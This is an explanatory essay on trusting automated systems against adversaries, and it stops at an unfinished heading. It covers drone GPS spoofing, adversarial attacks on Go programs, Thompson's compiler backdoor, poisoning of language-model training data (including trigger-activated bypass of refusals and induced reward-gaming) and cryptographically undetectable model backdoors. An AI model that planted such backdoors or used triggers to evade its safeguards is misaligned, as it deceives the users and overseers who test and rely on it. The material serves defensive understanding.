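# Trusting automated systems against an adversary: normal performance and resistance to subversion and deception

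## What does it mean to trust an automated system that someone is trying to defeat?

An automated system is a machine or program that makes and carries out decisions without a person approving each one. Some follow fixed rules, as a simple autopilot does, and others use models that learn their behaviour from data. Many work where somebody gains if they fail, such as battlefields, computer networks, financial markets and the open web. Anyone who depends on one there needs reason to think that it does its job on an ordinary day (its normal performance) and that it will keep doing so while an opponent tries to stop it (its resistance to attack). Most of the vocabulary of trust in machines comes from people who studied normal performance.

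An automated system can work well in normal conditions and still fail when someone deceives it, as a test at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico showed on 19 June 2012. An unmodified Hornet Mini, a ten-pound drone typical of those that police forces fly, was hovering about 60 feet above the ground. It held its position well by combining satellite (GPS) readings with those of an altimeter, a magnetometer and motion sensors. Then a University of Texas team 620 metres away broadcast counterfeit GPS signals. According to *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012), the counterfeits matched the real signals to within metres at the drone's antenna and overpowered them, so the receiver locked on to them at once. The team next shifted the false signals to imply that the drone was rising. The flight controller corrected for this false climb, and the drone dropped. A safety pilot stood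 by to keep it from drifting out of control.

Nothing in the drone had broken. Its controller corrected an apparent error in position, as it had done to keep the drone steady before the transmitter came on. The Texas team attacked its own drone, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, May 2026) reports Lithuania's account of Russia using the same technique in war, steering Ukrainian strike drones into NATO airspace with transmitters.

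### Why people hand over control

Keeping a person at the controls often does not work because the person is too slow. In *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on the security of AI agents, Dykstra (2026) describes a program that defends a computer network and may block an intruder's spread before a human operator could react. There can also be more software flaws than any team could rank by hand. In *Trust in AI*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) criticise armed forces for still putting too many people on tasks that technology does better and faster. Some places are also too dangerous for people. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, the US defence research agency DARPA set up a competition for robots that could do rescue and repair work in such places.

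When a system loses communications, an opponent may have cut them. In December 2011 Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer said the captors jammed the drone's link to its American operators, which put it into an autopilot mode that steered by GPS alone, and then fed it false coordinates. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims highly questionable, because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are very hard to counterfeit. But the sequence is possible, and it would let an opponent decide when the machine takes over.

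### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trusting a person usually means counting on their goodwill as well as their skill. Machines have no goodwill, so some writers object to talk of "trusting" them at all. Balis and O'Neill still use the word, but on their account a person trusts a system when they hold positive expectations of its behaviour, whatever one thinks about its intentions. They also note that most definitions of trust involve vulnerability, meaning that the person who trusts can be let down.

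*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with machines, offers the definition of trust that best suits this subject. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as switching the autopilot on and leaving it on. Trust and reliance usually go together, but one can occur without the other. A pilot may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Someone else may rely on a system they distrust because they have no other.

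Trustworthiness is a property of the system and does not depend on how anyone feels about it. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, treat it as the result of an objective assessment against suitable standards. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the current conditions. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust.

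Trust has good resolution when a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust. It has high temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from moment to moment rather than reflecting only the long-run average. The drone's capability collapsed as soon as the false signals took hold, so an operator who relied on its average record would have misplaced their trust on that flight, even though the record was a good guide to almost every other one.

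What should trust rest on? Lee and See give three grounds:

- Performance is what the automation does and has done, including its reliability and predictability.
- Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it within the designers' intent.

At White Sands, the drone's performance gave good grounds for trust because it hovered properly. Its process also looked sound, since blending several sensors and correcting for drift is a sensible way to hover. Only its purpose hinted at a problem, and only faintly. A drone that steers by civil GPS is designed for conditions in which GPS signals come from GPS satellites, but an operator would learn of that limit only if somebody had spelled it out.

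Errors of trust lead to errors of use, for which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard names. Misuse is overreliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. They blame it commonly on false alarms, and the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of healthy checks. Over 1,000 checks it will sound about eleven times, and ten of those will be false. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding sensibly to experience. (Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result.)

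### Failures that nobody chose

The cases that shaped this literature are mostly accidents. Lee and See open with an Airbus A320 that crashed because its pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take over. They also describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Their example of disuse is that some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of calibration back through worries about nuclear plants and a train accident near Baltimore. One early study it cites defined calibration as the relation between a user's reliance and the system's reliability. On this view, people would use the system for a while, and their trust would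 settle at the level its record deserved.

That is a reasonable procedure when failures come from faults and chance. But an opponent, unlike a fault, can wait until the operator has relaxed, so a long clean record helps the attack succeed. Mehrotra and colleagues mention an older finding that consistent, reliable performance on tasks operators do not fully understand may itself encourage "blind reliance".

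Lee and See observe that automation "lacks intentionality" and embodies only its designers' intentions, so their account considers the aims of only two parties, the designer and the user. An attack adds a third party, who wants the system to fail and chooses how. The accident literature treats misuse and disuse as mistakes to prevent through training or design, but an attacker can cause them deliberately. False readings that look normal can keep an operator relying on a system that has already failed, and repeated false alarms can lead the operator to switch off a working one.

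Engineers who list the qualities of a trustworthy system have generally treated resistance to an opponent as a separate quality. Chance and colleagues, for example, sort these qualities into eight categories. Among them, reliability is consistent function under specified conditions, robustness includes overcoming adverse conditions and correcting faults, and security includes protection against "intentional subversion or forced failure". A system that rates highly for reliability may still be insecure. People lose this distinction when they merge all eight categories into a single feeling that the system is good.

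### Why calibrated trust is not enough

Dykstra argues that calibrated trust is necessary but not enough for security, because attackers manipulate the information people use to judge how much to trust a system. The weaknesses Dykstra says they can exploit include alert fatigue, misleading summaries, unclear authority and gaps in the record of where evidence came from.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what a system can do in the conditions at hand. Defenders of this older idea can fairly say that those conditions include any opponent, so a perfectly calibrated person needs nothing more. This seems right by definition, but the definition doesn't explain how to become calibrated. People calibrate their trust using evidence, and in a contested setting the opponent can manipulate some of that evidence. Someone judging the White Sands drone by its own reported position would have been relying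 on a number the attackers controlled. Checking that number more closely would not have helped, though an independent measurement might have.

Dykstra's proposal is to make the limits of understanding explicit. Nobody fully understands a complex system, so partial understanding is permanent, and the aim is to make it accountable. Six conditions have to hold:

- Claims about the system have a stated scope and stated assumptions.
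- People can inspect the evidence independently of the system that produced it.
- Named people answer for accepting that evidence and the uncertainty left over.
- The remaining unknowns are visible.
- The people concerned can act on what they learn.
- Somebody keeps the whole account up to date as the system changes.

For the drone, the first condition would change "it hovers reliably" to "it hovers reliably when the GPS signals are genuine", and the second would call for some check on position that does not depend on GPS. Neither condition stops the attack, but with both the operator would know what the drone's good record covers.

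Dykstra argues from worked examples and offers no measurements of whether organisations that meet the six conditions suffer fewer successful attacks. He presents the paper as a framework and concedes that unknown unknowns will remain, and that attackers may target the accountability records themselves by tampering with logs or overwhelming reviewers. The drone example is still enough to establish the narrower claim that an opponent can corrupt the evidence on which trust depends.

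### Subversion, deception and the opponent behind them

An opponent can change a system, or leave it unchanged and deceive it. Subversion means changing the system (its code, training data, model weights, hardware or credentials) so that it is no longer what its owners tested. The classic example comes from the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who in 1984 described altering a compiler, the program that turns human-written source code into machine instructions. The altered compiler inserted a secret entrance whenever it compiled a system's login program, and reinserted the alteration whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Someone reading the source code would find nothing wrong. Dykstra concludes that an attacker can plant behaviour at exactly the point where inspection stops.

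Deception gives a system false or crafted inputs so that it acts wrongly, without altering the system itself. White Sands was pure deception, and an engineer who took the drone apart afterwards would have found nothing changed. The distinction is slightly less clear for models that learn. Poisoned training data enters as a false input but changes the model, so it counts here as subversion. Plain jamming, which drowns a signal in noise, is neither deception nor subversion, though the Iranian story suggests it can make a later deception easier.

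An adaptive adversary also studies the system and its defences and changes the attack to suit. Ukraine defends itself against Russia's Geran attack drones partly by disrupting the satellite signals they steer by. In October 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reported a defence adviser's warning that the drones could now navigate by stored pictures of the terrain, which makes the disruption matter less. An adviser to Ukraine's president warned the same month that Ukraine might have to darken its roads and highways if camera-guided drones attacked in large numbers at night. By December, Russia was studying how to steer by the Earth's magnetic field, according to *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026). Any success rate Ukraine's jammers achieved against the older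 Gerans was therefore against a drone that Russia has since improved.

A claim that a system resists attack means little unless it specifies the attack. A threat model does this by stating what the opponent wants, what they know, what they can interfere with and what resources they have. In a rough threat model for the 2012 test, the opponent wants to steer or crash a civil drone. They know its true position to within metres as it flies, and for fine control they also need to know how its autopilot responds. They can interfere only with the radio signals that reach its antenna. As for resources, Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers around the world could build a comparable transmitter from scratch with a year of dedicated work, and that a cheap off-the-shelf signal simulator would be enough if the aim were only to disrupt the flight.

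Threat models go out of date. Livingstone reports that Lithuania counted three Russian spoofing transmitters in Kaliningrad at the start of 2025 and 36 in May 2026, with a reach of up to 450 kilometres. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reported that jamming and spoofing from Kaliningrad were still affecting the paths of Ukrainian drones that November. A designer could reasonably have dismissed this opponent as too rare to plan for in 2012, but could not defend that decision now.

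### Two questions for anyone who delegates

Anyone who hands a decision to an automated system needs to know whether it works and whether an opponent could subvert or deceive it. Trials, operating records and an understanding of the design help show whether it works. Judging whether it can resist an opponent requires a threat model, and then either a serious attempt to defeat the system or an argument that the opponent described in the model cannot do so.

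Shepard and colleagues proposed requiring civil drones' navigation systems to pass a test of resistance to attack. A laboratory would replay four set attacks, and a system would pass if, for each one, it was either unaffected or able to detect the attack. The requirement would have applied to non-recreational drones over 18 pounds in US national airspace. It would have exempted the Hornet Mini they had just captured, which weighed about ten pounds.

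## Why does good normal performance say little about behaviour under attack?

The Hornet Mini's good record was an average over ordinary flights, but an opponent needs only one input on which the system fails.

### The average and the worst case

Write x for an input to the system, such as a sensor reading, an email or a board position. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it copes, and let D(x) be the probability that ordinary use produces x. The failure rate in normal conditions is then

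p = Σ D(x) · f(x)

where Σ adds up the terms for every possible input. An input that hardly ever turns up adds hardly anything to p, however badly the system handles it.

For resistance to attack, let A be the set of inputs that an opponent can find and afford to send. The quantity that matters is

w = max f(x), taken over all x in A

which is 1 if A contains a single failing input and 0 if it contains none. The probabilities D(x) do not appear in it, so a small p puts no ceiling on w. Ordinary use may never produce the failing input at all, just as it would never have produced the Texas team's counterfeit signals. Such an input adds nothing to p and still makes w equal to 1. (If the system behaves partly at random, f(x) is its chance of failing on x, and w is the highest chance the opponent can reach.)

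These formulas describe deception. Subversion swaps f for a different function, so the old trials no longer apply.

Suppose engineers run n independent trials on inputs typical of ordinary use and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, three million trials without a failure put the upper limit at about one in a million.

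That is a strong result about ordinary use, but it still leaves many failures for an opponent to find. If the system can receive a billion different inputs, all equally likely, a thousand of them could make it fail. An opponent who finds one can send it repeatedly, at times of their choosing, and the system will fail every time unless it behaves randomly.

Identical copies widen the gap between normal performance and performance under attack. Suppose 1,000 copies of a program each make one decision a minute, with a failure rate of one in a million. In normal use, one copy somewhere fails about every thousand minutes, and two fail in the same minute only about once in four years. Failures rarely coincide because the copies receive different inputs. An opponent who sends an input that causes failure to every copy makes them all fail at once. Engineers often keep spares in case a part wears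 out, but a spare that runs the same program will fail on the same input.

### The limits of testing without an opponent

Even when nobody is attacking, testing supports weaker claims than people often want. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, started from requirements that engineers had already adopted, the best known being fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation in civil airliners. This requirement is not absurd, since by their account a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure within 30 years. But by the rule of three, showing through testing alone that a system meets it would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

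Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find and fix the frequent faults early, and the rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

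A fault that rare is close to harmless to an ordinary user. But an opponent who searches for failing inputs has no particular reason to prefer common faults to rare ones, so the faults that remain after long testing may be just as useful for an attack as the ones the testers removed.

Littlewood and Strigini say that predicting a program's reliability from tests requires test inputs that are statistically representative of the inputs in real use. They add that, when they wrote, nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. An opponent deliberately changes the environment, so tests under normal conditions may not predict how the program will behave under attack.

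Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their basic message was still valid. Faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, but doubts about the test equipment mattered more in such tests. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

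### Beating a superhuman Go program

The board game Go is an unusually well-measured example of the gap between p and w. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's groups. Go programs should be hard to attack. The best ones are stronger than any human, an attacker can only place a stone or pass, and the programs learn by playing against an opponent from their first game, although that opponent is a copy of the program itself.

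In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in "visits" per move. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

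Researchers trained an adversary program from random weights by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own side's moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. An adversary that always loses learns little, so the researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo. As the adversary's win rate rose, they moved to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more deeply.

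The first adversary was trained with only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

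So Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched version. This took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and it produced an adversary with a completely different method. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched version at ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

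KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning gave no useful warning. In the games it lost, they were typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

Human amateurs beat this adversary. It never learned to play Go well, because its training rewarded it only for beating one particular opponent. Its moves do little except set up a position that KataGo misreads, and a person can see that the ring of stones is in danger and save it. So amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. A rating based on ordinary games cannot represent this cycle, because it places every player on a single scale of strength.

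People can also use the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played unaided. The project's *Human games* page records that Pelrine beat a top KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games on a public Go server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

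Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the adversary plays so badly that it should have lost every game. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, and other people have since used the ring attack against more programs. Different systems may therefore fail on the same input if their makers trained them in similar ways.

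KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practised with it. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before them. The users were mostly trying to play good Go, so three years of their games tested KataGo's normal performance thoroughly but were a poor test of its resistance to attack.

### Three defences, and what broke them

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded within weeks, and from December 2022 the program started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though the network used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved network, and it won 47% of 400 games with a slightly different version of the same attack, even when the network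 used 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Induces a pointless gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
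| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A different kind of network | Ring around several small groups | 65,536 | 78% |

The first defence was to continue Wu's own method for longer. By December 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. One new attacker then found a weakness unrelated to rings, leading KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a position stopped it from recapturing. A second attacker used rings again. Its win rate fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 visits per move, according to *Beyond the Board*, the team's plain-language account. Wu added positions from both attacks to the training, but another attacker beat the resulting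 network with a bigger ring.

For the second defence, the team alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. After nine rounds, the final network could beat all eight earlier attackers. The ninth attacker still beat it in 42% of games, and training that attacker took 26% as much compute as training the defender. Training a separate attacker took less than 5% as much. It did well against shallow search but won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

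The third defence used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly, so it might avoid the problem. The team trained one to roughly the level of the top human players, but a ring attack beat it too. They conclude that the fault probably lies in learning through self-play, or in deep learning more generally.

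All of the defences still increased the computing needed for an attack, and defending against any fixed attack took little computing. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Producing that collection is difficult, because in the nine-round experiment finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed convolutional and transformer layers and cut their measure of the ring attack's success from 70.44% to 23.91%. They tested on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so the figure describes resistance to a fixed attack. Wu's training also did very well against a fixed attack, but not against a new one trained later.

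In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), reported that Shin received a two-stone head start, and in the deciding game had five hours to think while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Shin avoided fights and built safe territory, which is good ordinary Go. Pelrine, by contrast, had beaten a KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. The versions and time limits were different, so the two handicaps aren't directly comparable. Still, the world's best player needed a head start to beat KataGo at normal Go, while an expert who knew its weakness could win even after giving it one.

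The weakness may still be there. In August 2026 Ke Jie, a former champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo, said in a livestream that people can now beat the top programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine handicap stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). This is a player's opinion, not a test.

### Does resistance cost ordinary performance?

Even a defence that works may not be worth using if it makes the system worse at its job. Some defences weaken a system only slightly. KataGo with the rule against early passing won 456 of 1,000 games against KataGo without it. Heavier defences may do more harm. Wu kept ring positions to a small share of the training to preserve KataGo's normal play. Tseng and colleagues cared more about resistance, so they played 18% of the training games against the attacker and were willing to accept some loss of strength.

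The trade-off is better known from image classifiers. Training a classifier on adversarial examples (images altered to fool it) usually makes it more accurate on altered images and less accurate on clean ones. Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) proves that it is in a simple artificial case.

Suppose a classifier must tell cats from dogs using one strong clue, which is right 90% of the time, and 100 independent weak clues. Each weak clue is a noisy number whose mean is 0.3 standard deviations towards the right answer, so it is right only about 62% of the time. The average of all 100 is right 99.9% of the time, so a classifier trained on clean data will rely on it. If an attacker then shifts every clue 0.6 standard deviations towards the wrong answer, the mean of each weak clue ends up on the wrong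 side, and their average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The shift is too small to flip the strong clue, so a classifier that uses only that clue is still right 90% of the time.

No other classifier can avoid the trade-off in this example. If a classifier gets a fraction δ of clean inputs wrong, it can get at most a fraction 9δ of attacked inputs right, so 99% accuracy on clean inputs allows at most 9% under attack.

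Yang and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images are different. In the standard image collections they examined, pictures of different classes were further apart than an attacker's small alterations could reach. A classifier can therefore, in principle, be both accurate and resistant to these alterations, and the loss of accuracy seen in practice comes from how classifiers are trained.

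The Go results give some support to both sides. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no fundamental trade-off of this kind, since perfect play would hold up against every opponent. KataGo stayed vulnerable anyway, so resistance can be hard to achieve even without such a trade-off. For anyone deciding whether to rely on a system now, the dispute probably matters less than the measurements, because that system was trained with today's methods. They need separate figures for its accuracy on clean inputs and on attacked ones.

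Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a military system's safety from enemy action depends largely on sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative design needed for safety from accidental faults. They gave this conflict as a reason why military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones.

### Does a record under daily attack count?

Spam filters look like a counterexample. Spammers try to beat them every day, so a filter's record already includes attacks. In the notation above, spammers send so many inputs from A that these make up much of D. A filter that has let through only one spam message in a thousand for several years therefore seems to resist attack.

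The objection is right about spam. Spammers earn money only by sending messages, so they have little reason to hold back a trick that works, and one message that gets through is worth about as much as another. Users notice the failures and complain, so the filter's owners can count them and fix the cause. Next month's spammers will probably have much the same aims and budgets as this month's, so the recent failure rate is a fair forecast, at least for typical spammers. It is a much weaker guide to how the filter would do against an intelligence agency that wants to get a single message to a single official.

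Even a long record of defeated attacks can be misleading when the opponent adapts. The rule of three assumes independent trials, but an adaptive adversary learns from each one. The Go network that went through nine rounds of training had a good record against eight attackers but lost 42% of its games to the ninth.

The record also fails as evidence when the opponent has a reason to wait. Using an attack tends to reveal it, as happened with the ring attack, which Wu began training against within weeks of its publication. Suppose each everyday use of an attack gains the opponent g, and after each use the attack still works with probability s. Using it at every opportunity gains g + sg + s²g + … = g/(1 − s) on average. Saving it for a decisive moment gains a single larger amount, G, if nobody fixes the weakness first. If s is 0.9, waiting is better once G is more than ten times g.

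A spammer has no decisive moment to wait for and gains about as much by attacking now as by attacking later, so it makes sense to attack now. An army that can misdirect its enemy's drones gains far more by doing so on the first morning of an offensive than during a quiet month before it. If the army waits, the drones will have a clean record up to that morning.

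## How can an opponent subvert or deceive an automated system?

An opponent can attack a system while engineers are still building it, years before the opponent wants it to fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI for the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks partly by when they happen. During training, an attacker may control some of the data, its labels, the model's parameters or the code. Once the model is in use, the attacker often controls only its inputs. Each of these kinds of control undermines a different piece of evidence that the system's owner might rely on.

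### A compiler that hides its own alteration

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains step by step how to build the altered compiler described earlier, which inserts a backdoor into the Unix login program.

The trick works because engineers often write a compiler in the language it compiles and use the old version to compile the new one. Information can then survive in the executable (the file that a computer runs) after someone has deleted it from the source. Thompson's harmless example is `\v`, which C programmers write for the vertical tab character. A programmer has to write once in the compiler's source that `\v` means character number 11. After that version has been compiled, the source can define `\v` as `\v`, because the compiler used to compile it already contains the number.

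Thompson's attack uses the same effect:

1. Alter the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, the result also accepts a password that the attacker knows.
2. Add a second alteration that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both alterations into the new compiler. (Thompson based this on a self-reproducing program, which outputs its own text and can carry any other text along with it.)
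3. Compile this source once, install the result as the official compiler, and delete both alterations from the source.

The source is now clean, but anyone who recompiles it with the installed compiler gets both alterations back, so neither reviewing the source nor rebuilding from it helps. Ordinary testing will not help much either. If the extra password is eight lower-case letters, each random guess of that form has about one chance in 200 billion of being right.

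Thompson's conclusion that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself" now looks too bleak, at least for compilers. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a check that uses a second compiler from a different origin. In the simplest case, the tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The resulting file differs from the suspect compiler, since the two compilers translate code differently, but it should behave the same way. The tester then uses this file to compile the same source again. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, the new file should match it bit for bit.

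Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. The second compiler must not contain the same hidden alteration, and compiling the same source twice must give the same file. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source. Thompson also warned that alterations get harder to detect at lower levels, such as a processor's microcode.

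### Poisoned training data

A learned model's behaviour comes largely from its training data rather than from source code that sets it out. For a large language model, much of that data is text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can publish text there to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data the attacker controls. This made large models seem safer, because even a small percentage of their training data is more text than an attacker could plausibly plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary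 text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and failed with 100. In the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and it scored about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned model.

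These backdoors are narrow, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether those planted in early training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch to German. Still, a developer cannot assume that a huge training set will cancel the effect of a few hundred bad documents.

Adding clean data can make poisoned training data work when it would fail alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers, all containing only numbers, as the poison. A fresh copy of the model trained on these answers never answered in German. But a copy trained on the same answers plus 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written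 for other users answered 72% of test questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, and none when it did not. Training on twenty times as much poison without clean data produced German answers to at most 4% of questions.

They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so either could account for the German. Suppose the task is a strong feature of size 3 and the name a weak one of size 1, and let u and v be the weights the model learns for them. The poisoned examples require 3u + v = 1. Training tends to favour small weights, and the solution with the smallest u² + v² is u = 0.3 and v = 0.1. A question from Michael on some other subject then gets a score of only 0.1 for German. The clean lists also require 3u = 0, so v must be 1, and the same question scores 1.

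An auditor who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone may therefore find nothing wrong. Clarke and colleagues found the same effect with more worrying behaviour, using examples of a model gaming its grading criteria under a prompt that asked it to. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, about the same as the untrained model. When clean data made up 80% of the training mixture, the rate rose to 15.7%. These experiments used small models, and clean data is not always necessary. In one run, a Gemma model learned the German backdoor from 100,000 poisoned examples alone.

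### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A company that trains a model for someone else has far more control over it than an outsider who plants web pages. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays such a company for a program to approve or refuse loans. The bank tests the program on applications it has kept back and finds it accurate. But the company has a secret key that lets it change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the program approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

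Let h be the classifier that honest training would produce, with outputs 1 for approve and −1 for refuse. The dishonest company delivers a different classifier, h̃. For any application x, the key gives a similar application x′ such that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h without the key. "Efficient" here means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

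One version works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message. The altered program checks whether some inconspicuous digits of the input are a valid signature for the rest, and changes its answer if they are. Without the key, finding even one input on which h̃ and h differ would mean forging a signature. The failure rate in normal use, p, stays practically the same, but the company can make the program fail on any application it chooses. The change is guaranteed to stay hidden only from testers who run the program without looking inside it.

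Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who can inspect every weight and all the training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. The researchers prove that the backdoors stay hidden in two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume, as much of cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently. It is an open question whether the same is possible for other popular training methods.

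If no test of the finished model can find the backdoor, the evidence has to come from how the company trained it. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and require a mathematical proof that the company ran the training correctly. Such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training alone, and it helps much less when the bank is paying for the company's expertise as well as its computers. Extra training does not remove the signature backdoor. Adding random noise to each application can disable a backdoor, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes are.

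An attacker who can only poison data has less power than this. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. If those examples are enough for the model to learn what counts as a trigger, a defender with an equal number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and someone who doesn't know about the backdoor will probably have none. Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that one exists, so it seems more useful after an incident than before one. It also doesn't protect the bank from a supplier who tampers with weights or random numbers.

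### Changes after the tests

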